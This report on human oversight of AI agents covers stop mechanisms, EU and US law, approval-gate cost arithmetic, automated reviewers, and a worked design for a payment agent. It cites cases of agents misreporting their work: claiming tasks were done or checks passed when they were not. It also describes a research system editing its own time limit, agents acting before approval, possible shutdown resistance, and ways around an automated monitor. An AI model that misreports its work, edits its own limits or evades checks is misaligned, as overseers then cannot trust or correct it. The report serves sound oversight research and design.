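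### The limits of a halt

A circuit breaker depends on what researchers call interruptibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines this as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the mechanism. Reversal is the hardest to guarantee. The supplier company can cancel a payment that is still in the queue, but it may never recover one that has reached a thief. The document makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects when necessary.

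Circuit breakers are better at limiting a run of errors than at preventing a single one. Under a daily cap of €200,000, an €18,000 payment to a fraudster goes through without tripping the breaker. If one action can do irreversible harm, the company needs a check before that action, because a breaker that counts actions or adds up their value can detect the harm only afterwards.

Stopping an agent midway through a task can also do damage. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent arranging a meeting for five people that is switched off after sending only two invitations. They suggest that agents prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that tells the two guests the meeting may not happen. A payment agent also needs a fallback, because if it stops after instructing the bank but before updating the accounts, it may pay the same invoice again when it restarts. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge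 that fallbacks become harder to maintain as tasks grow more complex, and that some may need a second agent to run them.

People can't assume that an agent will stop when told to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that a sufficiently capable agent may resist shutdown to preserve its goals, and recommends stop mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning. Shavit and colleagues add that stopping an agent should also stop any other agents it has started.

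Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. When someone could in principle have stopped an agentic system but did not, they usually lacked the technical means. The 80% figure probably overstates how often stops fail, since a stop that works early enough may leave no incident to record.

Even a working off switch becomes harder to use as people come to depend on the system it turns off. Shavit and colleagues compare this with the banking system and the electricity grid, which nobody can shut down without very serious consequences. If the company no longer employs anyone who can pay suppliers by hand, halting the agent for a week means paying no suppliers for a week. The finance manager would still have the authority to keep the agent halted, but would find that authority very hard to use.

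The same costs create pressure to reset too early. Suppliers complain and late fees grow while payments stay frozen, and waiting has no visible benefit if the alarm turns out to be false. A reset is easier to justify when it has its own condition, such as reaching the packaging supplier by phone.

Anthropic faced this kind of pressure in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, citing a demonstrated way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, while arguing that nobody had shown any harm. It then trained a classifier to block the bypass and restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. Perez notes that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of staged reopening. None of the forty laws and other governance documents in the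 study fully specifies when a halted system may resume.

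## What does the law require, and who is answerable when oversight fails?

Laws on human oversight rarely require a person to approve each action. From December 2027, the European Union will require companies to build some AI systems so that a trained person can understand, override and stop them. US military policy calls for human judgment over the use of force, which people can exercise well before a weapon fires. Both approaches can leave someone responsible for a system they lack the means to control.

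### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sorts systems by risk, and its Article 14 requires human oversight only for high-risk ones. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its maker intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, which include education, employment and law enforcement. The supplier company's payment agent probably fits neither description, so Article 14 would not require anyone to check the €18,000 payment. The article would apply if the company bought an agent to sort job applications.

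The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's general definitions are wide enough to cover them. Deciding which agents are high-risk is harder. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines call for assessing an agentic system as a whole, so a company probably can't avoid the rules by splitting an agent into harmless-looking parts.

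The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things the system must enable its overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table's examples apply them to the agent that sorts job applications.

| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the agent handles foreign qualifications badly, and notice if rejections suddenly double |
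| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a ranked list invites agreement |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what a score of 62 means |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Put a rejected applicant back on the list |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt the agent before it sends the next rejections |

These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that builds the system. The deployer, the company that uses it, must assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if serious risks appear. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the provider must specify oversight measures, but the deployer, whose staff do the overseeing, has no clear duty to put them into practice. The deployer's general duty to follow the provider's instructions may not be enough to require a complicated oversight arrangement.

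None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for the sensitive uses in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not change Article 14's wording, but it exempts most systems already in use on those dates unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities must still make their systems comply by August 2030. An agent the company buys in early 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, although replacing its model might count as a significant change and end the exemption.

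### Does Article 14 put people in the loop or on it?

Article 14 mostly describes a person on the loop, who monitors the system and can override or stop it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. On their view, someone who must approve every decision and does so without thinking is in the loop but is not overseeing anything. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) similarly interprets the article as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that they be present.

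The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, which puts both of them in the loop. According to the Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of the two may be the person operating the system. National or EU law can lift the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where two checks would be disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can do great harm.

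Agents fit the article badly. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and can feasibly halt or reverse its actions. An overseer who restores a rejected applicant to a list can't undo the applicant's decision to take another job. An agent's output is also difficult to interpret if it is false. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites cases in which agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not.

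A person can approve each action an agent takes in a long task, but this is slow and people do it poorly. Claude Code required such approval by default until August 2026, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) overstates the problem in calling it "impossible by construction".

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose doing much of the oversight work before the agent starts. Their example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Checking each reply would defeat the agent's purpose, and a monthly summary would come too late to prevent a breach of confidence. So she writes down rules, values and conditions for escalation, lets the agent work within them, then inspects its records and revises the rules. The agent might decline routine invitations on its own but have to ask before mentioning unpublished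 results.

Baum and colleagues think the proposal is arguably compatible with Article 14. The article requires effective oversight while the system is in use, including a way to stop it, so limits set in advance would probably satisfy it only if someone could also step in during the run. The proposal allows for this because its escalation conditions bring the person back at chosen moments.

### What counts as a human decision under the GDPR?

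Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. The article protects only individuals, so it would not help the packaging supplier, but it might help a freelance designer if the agent cut off their work on suspicion of fraud.

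Baum and Laux say that the wording is naturally read as requiring a person in the loop, and that a person who merely rubber-stamps decisions could satisfy it. Courts have asked for more. Drivers sued Uber after it removed them from its app for alleged fraud, and in 2021 a Dutch court accepted that staff had been sufficiently involved in the decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in 2023, because Uber had not shown that the staff's part was much more than symbolic. The reviewers worked remotely in Kraków, and the drivers had no chance to give their side before Uber removed them.

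Also in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice examined an earlier step in the process in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final choice. A company that wants its reviewer to count as real human involvement should therefore be able to show that the reviewer has their own information and sometimes reaches a different answer.

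### Weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 sets policy on autonomy in weapons. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. The judgment can concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not have to include control over each shot. For example, a commander might activate a missile defence system for one hour in one area and let it select and fire at targets by itself during that time. This could satisfy the directive even with the commander out of the loop for each shot.

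The directive also requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. It does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, such as an agent that breaks into an enemy network.

In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Department says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. The first claim is misleading if "in the loop" means approving each action, because the directive defines a class of weapons that need no further human intervention once activated.

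On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to warn against shortening tests or weakening human judgment. The update was still pending in early September, when the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that the deadline was near.

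Some senators want to write the standard into law, which a department could not change alone. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June the Armed Services Committee put the standard into its draft of the annual defence bill and added a requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". These changes would not make the standard more precise.

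CSIS argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, the rules may focus on the drone rather than the software that chooses its target.

### Britain's call for an agreement

On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

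This is still a proposal and binds nobody. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. Much will depend on what "control" means. If it means approving each action, companies already break the principle every day. Most governments could sign without changing much if it means being able to switch a system off, and competition gives countries a reason to prefer this weaker meaning.

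### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they depend on people being able to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people mostly can't do. Green argues that the policies therefore offer little protection, but reassure people enough that agencies can adopt systems they could not otherwise justify. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

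Green proposes instead that an agency should have to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all, and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review the plan and approve or reject it before the agency could use the system.

The argument is persuasive for repetitive approvals, where reviewers have done very badly in tests, but weaker for tasks where people know something the system doesn't. The alternative would need adapting for private companies because the public doesn't vote on how they pay their suppliers, but a regulator or an insurer could ask for the same evidence.

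The cost of testing is a practical obstacle to checking oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to empirical studies that need a lot of resources. A checklist can confirm that the hiring agent has a stop button and that its overseer took a course. Only a study can show whether the overseer notices when the agent wrongly rejects good applicants, and the company might have to repeat it whenever the model changes. Without such evidence, a completed checklist could come to count as "effective" oversight under Article 14.

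### The moral crumple zone

The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, which are usually companies. Authorities can fine them, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that people who are harmed can't sue under the Act and must rely on other laws. One is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* explains that the directive lets courts presume a product was defective in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive compensates only individuals, so the supplier company could not use it to recover €18,000.

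Blame often falls on someone with much less power than a company. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can bear the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it.

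The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this description. Uber had removed the safeguards other than the operator, but prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The operator had been watching a video and was partly to blame, but only the company could have kept the safeguards in place. Prosecutors focused mainly on the last person who could have acted.

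A clerk who approves 300 payments with one button is in a similar position. If one payment goes to a thief, the record will show that the clerk approved it, but not that the screen hid the new bank account. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users now bear almost all the burden of overseeing agents, while the tools they need are virtually absent. Companies tell people to double-check an agent's work, and this warning can shift responsibility to users even if it doesn't improve any decisions.

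### Humanwashing

Companies can also make a system look safer by appointing someone to oversee it in name only. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate the environmental benefits of their products. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" sounds reassuring but hides what the person can see, when they can step in and whether stepping in makes any difference.

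The phrase "in the loop" has two meanings, which is part of the problem. When a colleague keeps someone in the loop, that person receives information but usually doesn't have to act. A person in a control loop also sends instructions back. A company can use the phrase in the first sense and let customers assume the second.

Companies can benefit legally from this vagueness about the human's role. Wilson and colleagues note that a decision with some human involvement may fall outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, would have excluded some systems in which a human played a role, giving companies another reason to say that a human was involved.

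Wilson and colleagues would drop the loop metaphor for most decision systems, because a system that scores a loan application has no loop for anyone to be in. This objection is less convincing for agents, which act, read the result and act again. Their practical test, which is useful in both cases, is to ask what effect the person is supposed to have and what evidence shows that they have it. The claim that "a human reviews every payment" would fail this test if the company had never measured how many bad payments the human stops.

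### Does naming a responsible person help anyway?

One reply to these critics is that a person who must sign for a system has a reason to demand safeguards beforehand, even if that person catches few errors. US law has used this incentive since 2002 by requiring the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify the company's accounts, with penalties for false certification.

The incentive works better when the person named has the authority to change the process. Suppose the supplier company loses two €18,000 payments a year to fraud, and could prevent both by phoning every supplier that changes its bank account, at a cost of €3,000 a year. A finance director who answers for the losses has good reason to introduce the calls, even if she never reviews a payment herself. A clerk who answers for them may have no authority to introduce the calls, and can only refuse more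 payments or look for another job. The clerk then becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for a process he can't change.

Baum and colleagues defend a version of this idea that they call strict moral answerability. The person who set the agent's limits must answer for what it does, even if they were not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. Being answerable here means owing the people affected an explanation, which is different from deserving punishment.

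They also separate four kinds of failure, each suggesting a different place to look for responsibility. For the €18,000 payment, the finance director may have written no rule about new accounts (specification). The software may have turned a rule about new accounts into one about new suppliers (translation). The agent may have ignored a correct rule (compliance), or nobody may have read the records that showed earlier mistakes (inspection). In any of these cases, the clerk who clicked "approve" may not be the right person to blame.

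Incentives have limits too. If a penalty is much smaller than what a company saves through careless automation, the company can treat it as a running cost. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that whether anyone can certify effective oversight depends on how large a penalty courts will enforce. A director can also respond to the threat of punishment by collecting signatures and training certificates, which are cheaper than safeguards and look good in court.

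## How should a system be designed around the role people can fill?

In a good design, people make only a few decisions, the ones where a mistake would do serious harm and be hard to undo. They get information that the agent did not write, and regular tests check whether they catch mistakes. Limits on what the agent can do, automated review and later audits have to cover everything else.

### When does an approval gate pay?

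An approval gate is worth having when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of one review

Suppose 0.5% of the supplier company's payments are wrong, each wrong payment loses €5,000, and each review costs €3 in clerk time. A clerk who catches 60% of the errors saves an average of 0.005 × 0.6 × €5,000, or €15 per payment. An overloaded clerk who catches 10% saves €2.50, less than the review costs. Review breaks even at a catch rate of 12%. At 13.6%, the rate at which testers caught Claude Code's dangerous commands, it would save €3.40 per payment, barely more than it costs.

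Adding gates can therefore make each gate worthless, because every new request takes attention away from the others. Suppose a simple rule can pick out the 15 riskiest of the day's 300 payments, such as those to new accounts, and those 15 contain 90% of the errors. The table compares the daily cost of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Losses that get through | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
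| No review | €7,500 | €0 | €7,500 |
| Review all 300, catching 60% | €3,000 | €900 | €3,900 |
| Review all 300, catching 10% | €6,750 | €900 | €7,650 |
| Review only the 15, catching 60% | €3,450 | €45 | €3,495 |

Having an overloaded clerk review all 300 payments costs more than reviewing none. Reviewing only the 15 costs the least, even if a clerk could stay attentive through all 300. Only about one in 1,900 of the other payments is wrong, so an attentive review of one saves €1.58 on average, which is less than the review costs.

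Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewer overload with 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer checked every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, so it shows how extra review could reduce safety but not how often it does. The 64% figure is also not a sensible target for ordinary work, since two thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous.

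The rule needs numbers that few companies have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a similar rule, which compares the harm from an unreviewed action with the cost of reviewing it. It adds that when errors spread to later actions, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even if the harm from a single one is less than the cost of reviewing it. But the book says that nobody has measured the harm per action, or how far errors spread, for agents in real use. It suggests that readers log an agent's actions for a week and mark each one as correct or harmful. At 300 payments a day, a week is enough to estimate a 0.5% error rate, but not the size of rare, very large losses. If a company could not survive one such loss, it should keep requiring human approval for actions that could cause one, however low the average harm is.

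### Where do builders put gates now?

Many builders already reserve human approval for consequential actions. Of the fifty published loop specifications that Macedo classified, 36% include human approval, mostly before actions that destroy something, affect live systems, spend money or reach outsiders. People in these designs authorise particular steps and leave most of the checking to tests. The fifty specifications reflect how enthusiasts design agents more than how companies run them.

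*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to build such a gate. Fixed rules first block forbidden actions, further rules allow low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. The rules depend on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it could do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a middle option, in which the agent takes a recoverable action and notifies a user who can undo it. Some actions, such as sending money, must wait for approval.

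The guide counts sending an email as recoverable, which is wrong for many emails. Nobody can retrieve a message that has given one supplier's bank details to another. Designers therefore have to consider what an action contains and who receives it, as well as its type. People may also disagree about what is risky. When Turan had a language model judge the 125 actions in three roles, the "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe and the "cautious" one only 45. A company has to settle such questions in writing before it can automate the sorting of actions by risk.

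Coding tools can avoid some of these judgements by restricting where an agent works, as Codex does with its sandbox. Similarly, a payment agent can draft payments freely in a system with no connection to the bank.

Some designers would also loosen gates based on the approval record. The guide suggests considering automatic approval for any type of action that users always approve, and *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) makes a similar suggestion. This is risky because a tired clerk who approves everything leaves the same record as a careful clerk who has seen only good payments. The record is useful evidence only if the company knows that the clerk would have refused a bad payment.

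### More than a stop button

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that putting a person into a workflow does not by itself create oversight. The person needs to know what the agent can do and how it fails, see what it is doing, control what it may do, and be able to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three. In the systems they observed, builders had focused on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. A clerk may have a cancel button, for example, but no way to see which accounts a supplier has used before.

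Passi and Singh divide oversight into steering the agent before it runs, monitoring it as it runs and auditing it afterwards. Steering includes setting limits, such as which files the agent can open, and giving it guidance. The biology laboratory they studied debated how much guidance to give. A sparse prompt left the agent to work out the method, while a detailed one risked telling it the solution. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the detailed one cost more to run. The supplier company faces a similar choice, because "Pay valid invoices" leaves the agent to decide what "valid" means, but writing a rule for every case could take longer than paying the invoices by hand.

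Limits work only if the agent can't change them. Passi and Singh describe how the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research and gave its experiments a time limit. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A payment agent's spending limit should therefore be set at the bank, where the agent can't edit it.

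For monitoring, Passi and Singh recommend showing people the few signs of failure they can act on, instead of a scrolling log. For audits, they suggest letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also want companies to name who may halt an agent, withdraw its passwords or demand a rerun, and to give those people time for the work. Their cases show that checking results alone can miss a bad method. Passi and Singh did not test whether the recommended features help people catch more errors.

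### Approving plans and batches

It helps to show people an agent's plan because they can change it before any work is done, and users reject plans far more often than commands. The plan's format also affects the feedback they give. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) compared the plans that coding agents normally write as chat text with structured plans that users could edit. Sixteen developers tried both. With the structured plans, they commented more often on how the software should behave and how to test it, and attached their comments to particular parts of the plan. The comparison measured feedback, so it doesn't show that the finished software had fewer faults.

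People can also approve a bad plan because it reads well. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of agents for everyday tasks, some participants missed flaws in plans they were supposed to fix. Even a good plan doesn't guarantee what the agent will do. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done and checked it instead of the code. *AgentLens* (2026), which examined coding agents' work records, found weak workflow discipline in 11 of 32 reviews, including cases where agents started work before anyone had approved the plan.

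Because an instruction to wait for approval does not by itself prevent an agent from acting, the software has to withhold the means of acting until a person approves. It then has to compare what the agent does with what the person saw. At the supplier company, the clerk could approve a list of payments, and the payment system could refuse any transfer whose amount or account number differed from the list.

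Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together. Reviewers can then see patterns they might miss if they checked each request separately. If requests to change the bank details of three suppliers arrive in the same week and all give the same new account, a clerk who sees them side by side is likely to notice. The clerk must still be able to refuse a single item. Otherwise, a batch of 300 payments can only be approved or rejected as a whole.

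### An automated reviewer that calls a person

Automated review can reduce the number of requests, but designers must then choose which cases reach a person. Anthropic's review system for Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in its own project without review, since users can reverse the edits. Most other actions go to a model that reviews them in two stages. The first stage is fast and errs towards blocking. It wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

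If those rates applied to the supplier company's 300 daily payments, the reviewer would block two or three a day, and about half of those would be wrong, which makes them excellent cases for a clerk to check. The roughly 24 payments a day that the first stage flagged and the second cleared would be much less useful to check, because only about 0.6% of them would be wrong, hardly more than in a random sample. Rates measured on code may not hold for invoices, but any company can do the same calculation with its own figures.

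Letting the agent try again after a block, as Claude Code does, suits programming, where there is often another way to do the job. But a blocked payment should go straight to a person, because an agent looking for another way to pay a suspicious invoice might split it into two payments.

Automated review also lowers the value of a human approval step after it. If the automated reviewer stops 83% of the errors first, the error rate among the payments it allows falls to about 0.085%. The same attentive clerk, checking all of those payments, then saves €2.55 per payment instead of €15, which is less than the €3 each check costs.

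Even a well-chosen referral is wasted if the person simply approves it, as participants in Yan's travel study did almost half the time.

### Evidence that the agent did not write

Giving the approver facts from outside the agent can improve those decisions, because agents' accounts of their own work are unreliable. In 13 of the 32 reviews in *AgentLens*, agents had overstated their checks or made claims that the record could not support, sometimes reporting success after a check had failed.

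Anthropic designed its automated reviewer to see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow a bad action. When Anthropic added the explanations and the tools' output, the reviewer did worse on the test of overstepping. A fluent explanation could mislead a person in the same way, though this experiment tested only a model.

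For the €18,000 invoice, ordinary software should fill in the approval screen. It can take the old account number from the company's records, the new one from the invoice and the supplier's phone number from the signed contract. If the agent supplied the phone number, it might copy the fraudster's number from the invoice, and the clerk would then call the fraudster, who would confirm the new account number.

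The check should also be quick. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats skimming as a trade-off between the effort of checking and the harm from a missed error, so even a conscientious reviewer may skim when that harm seems remote. It cites research in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Nearly all of this evidence predates agents that work for hours. Still, a screen that shows "€18,000 to an account you have never paid", with the phone number from the contract beside it, is easy to build and unlikely to do harm.

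The company should also record what the approver checked. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines code review at a financial technology startup. One engineer there left the line-by-line reading and the tests to agents, then checked the agents' findings before deciding. The platform recorded only "approved", as it would have if nobody had looked. After the startup made review compulsory for every account, reviewers asked for changes on 5.2% of proposals, up from 2.7%, but this doesn't show how closely they read the rest.

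### An inventory of methods

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper collects methods for keeping overseers alert and competent, mostly from research on older automation and on AI that gives advice. It reports no trials of its own. The table lists some of these methods and separates what studies have examined with agents from what remains untested.

| Method | Use at the supplier company | Evidence with agents |
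|---|---|---|
| Approval only for consequential actions | Approve new accounts instead of every payment | Simulated, but untested with people |
| Batch review | Show the day's risky payments together | Untested |
| Recording one's own judgement first | The clerk writes down a view before seeing the agent's | Untested |
| Questions at the moment of approval | "What would show that this account is false?" | Untested |
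| Tracking review times and refusals | Look for faster reviews with no more refusals | Records show approvals rising, but the benefit of tracking is untested |
| Planted errors | Add false invoices and count how many the clerk stops | Experiments have used them to measure reviewers, but their everyday effect is untested |
| Tracking requests for more information | Note whether the clerk asks more about large payments | New proposal, untested |
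| Checking whether the agent's style changes as people tire | Compare its summaries early and late in the day | New proposal, untested |
| Breaks, shifts and rotation | Two clerks take turns | Untested |
| Practice without AI | Each clerk processes some invoices by hand | Untested |
| Separating the reviewer from whoever benefits | The buyer who placed an order can't approve its payment | Untested |

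Asking people to record a judgement before they see the agent's answer is meant to stop that answer from shaping theirs. This could work for a clerk who knows the suppliers, and it leaves a record of how often the clerk and the agent disagree. The benefit may be modest, since in the medical trial where a clinician and an AI each gave an opinion, changing whose opinion came first moved the average score by only three points. Recording a judgement first also adds work to every review, so it makes sense for 15 payments a day but not for 300.

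The case for rotating reviewers rests partly on evidence that they change with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

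This looks like declining scrutiny, but the agents may also have improved, and better code needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not measure quality directly, so they could not separate the two explanations. They recommend rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, but tested neither. Rotation can also lose useful knowledge, since a clerk who has just taken over may not know that the packaging supplier has used the same bank for 20 years. Two clerks who alternate every few weeks would lose less of this knowledge than a large pool.

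Practice without AI is meant to prevent skill loss, and it is easier to justify for the people who must take over when the agent fails than for everyone who uses it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could reuse to judge performance. Targets could also distort the work. For example, a clerk who must refuse 2% of payments could refuse sound ones to meet the target. Early evidence suggests that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so a vendor that competes on convenience has a reason to leave such features out.

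### Testing the reviewer with planted errors

Planting errors is a way to measure the share of errors that a reviewer catches, which is the most important input to the gate rule. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists planting errors among its controls, along with capping each reviewer's workload and sorting requests by risk.

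Ten planted errors are enough to distinguish the good clerk from the overloaded one in the first example. A clerk who catches 60% of errors will catch at least three of the ten about 99% of the time, while one who catches 10% will do so only about 7% of the time. Planting ten errors at one a month would take most of a year, so the company should plant two a week at first. Ten are too few to detect a smaller decline, such as from 60% to 45%.

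The errors must resemble the ones that matter. The hidden defects that Dissanayake and colleagues used passed all the checks that participants could see, so they tested judgement. The company would learn little from an invoice with an obviously wrong total, because software can catch that. A better test would be an invoice that matches its order but lists a plausible new bank account.

Planting can also distort the measurement. If false invoices become common, clerks will look harder than they otherwise would, and the company will overestimate how well they do when real errors are rare. The extra vigilance may still be good for the company, provided it lasts and clerks don't mistake a real fraud for another test.

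### Who checks the automated reviewer?

An automated reviewer needs similar tests, and the choice of test cases can greatly change the result. Anthropic also tried its reviewer on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. The reviewer missed 5.7% of these, compared with 17% of the real cases of overstepping. There were only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. The two sets contain different kinds of harm, but a company that tested only with invented attacks could easily overestimate its reviewer.

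A reviewer can also fail by not examining the action at all. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) had an agent from one AI provider review work by an agent from another. The reviewing agent found a material problem in eight of 20 pieces of work. But when they deliberately broke parts of the process, they found that an earlier version of the system had reported successful reviews after receiving only part of the input. In another case, the reviewing program ended with an error, but the system still counted the review as complete because the verdict was in the right format.

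Accuracy tests would not reveal such faults, because they cover only cases in which the reviewer receives the whole action and finishes its work. An outside review in October 2026 also found gaps in one AI laboratory's monitoring coverage. The supplier company should test the connections as well as the model. It can run separate tests in which an invoice is cut short, the reviewer is switched off, or the reviewer returns an error, and confirm each time that the payment is held. A person should also examine a few approved payments every week, starting with the largest.

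### A design for the payment agent

The table below gives a full design for the supplier company. The amounts are illustrative, and the company would set them based on its own losses.

| Action | Role of people | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, match them with orders and draft payments | Out of the loop | The agent works where it can't send money |
| Enter sent payments in the accounts | Out of the loop | An accountant checks a sample every month |
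| Pay up to €1,000 to an approved account | Out of the loop | Automated review and a daily limit at the bank |
| Pay €1,000 to €50,000 to an approved account | On the loop | Automated review, then a two-hour queue that a clerk checks every hour, with unusual payments at the top |
| Pay more than €50,000 | In the loop | The finance manager sees the order, the delivery record and past payments |
| Add or change a supplier's bank account | In the loop | A clerk phones the number in the signed contract |
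| Pay an invoice that the automated reviewer blocked | In the loop | The agent can't resubmit it |
| Send a standard payment notice | Out of the loop | Fixed wording, and an address from the company's records |
| Send any other email outside the company | In the loop | A clerk sees the full text and the recipient |
| Resume payments after a circuit breaker trips | In the loop | The finance manager must first record the cause |
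| Change limits or payment rules, or delete records | The agent has no access | The finance director makes the change |

The most important gate is on changes to a supplier's bank account rather than on each payment. One phone call then protects every later payment to that supplier, and the clerk makes far fewer decisions. The bank enforces the gate by refusing transfers to any account that is not on the approved list. Shavit and colleagues make a similar point with an imaginary agent that is supposed to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake but buys a plane ticket to Japan. The agent's developer, the company deploying it or the user could have prevented the purchase, and so could the airline, by requiring a person's consent.

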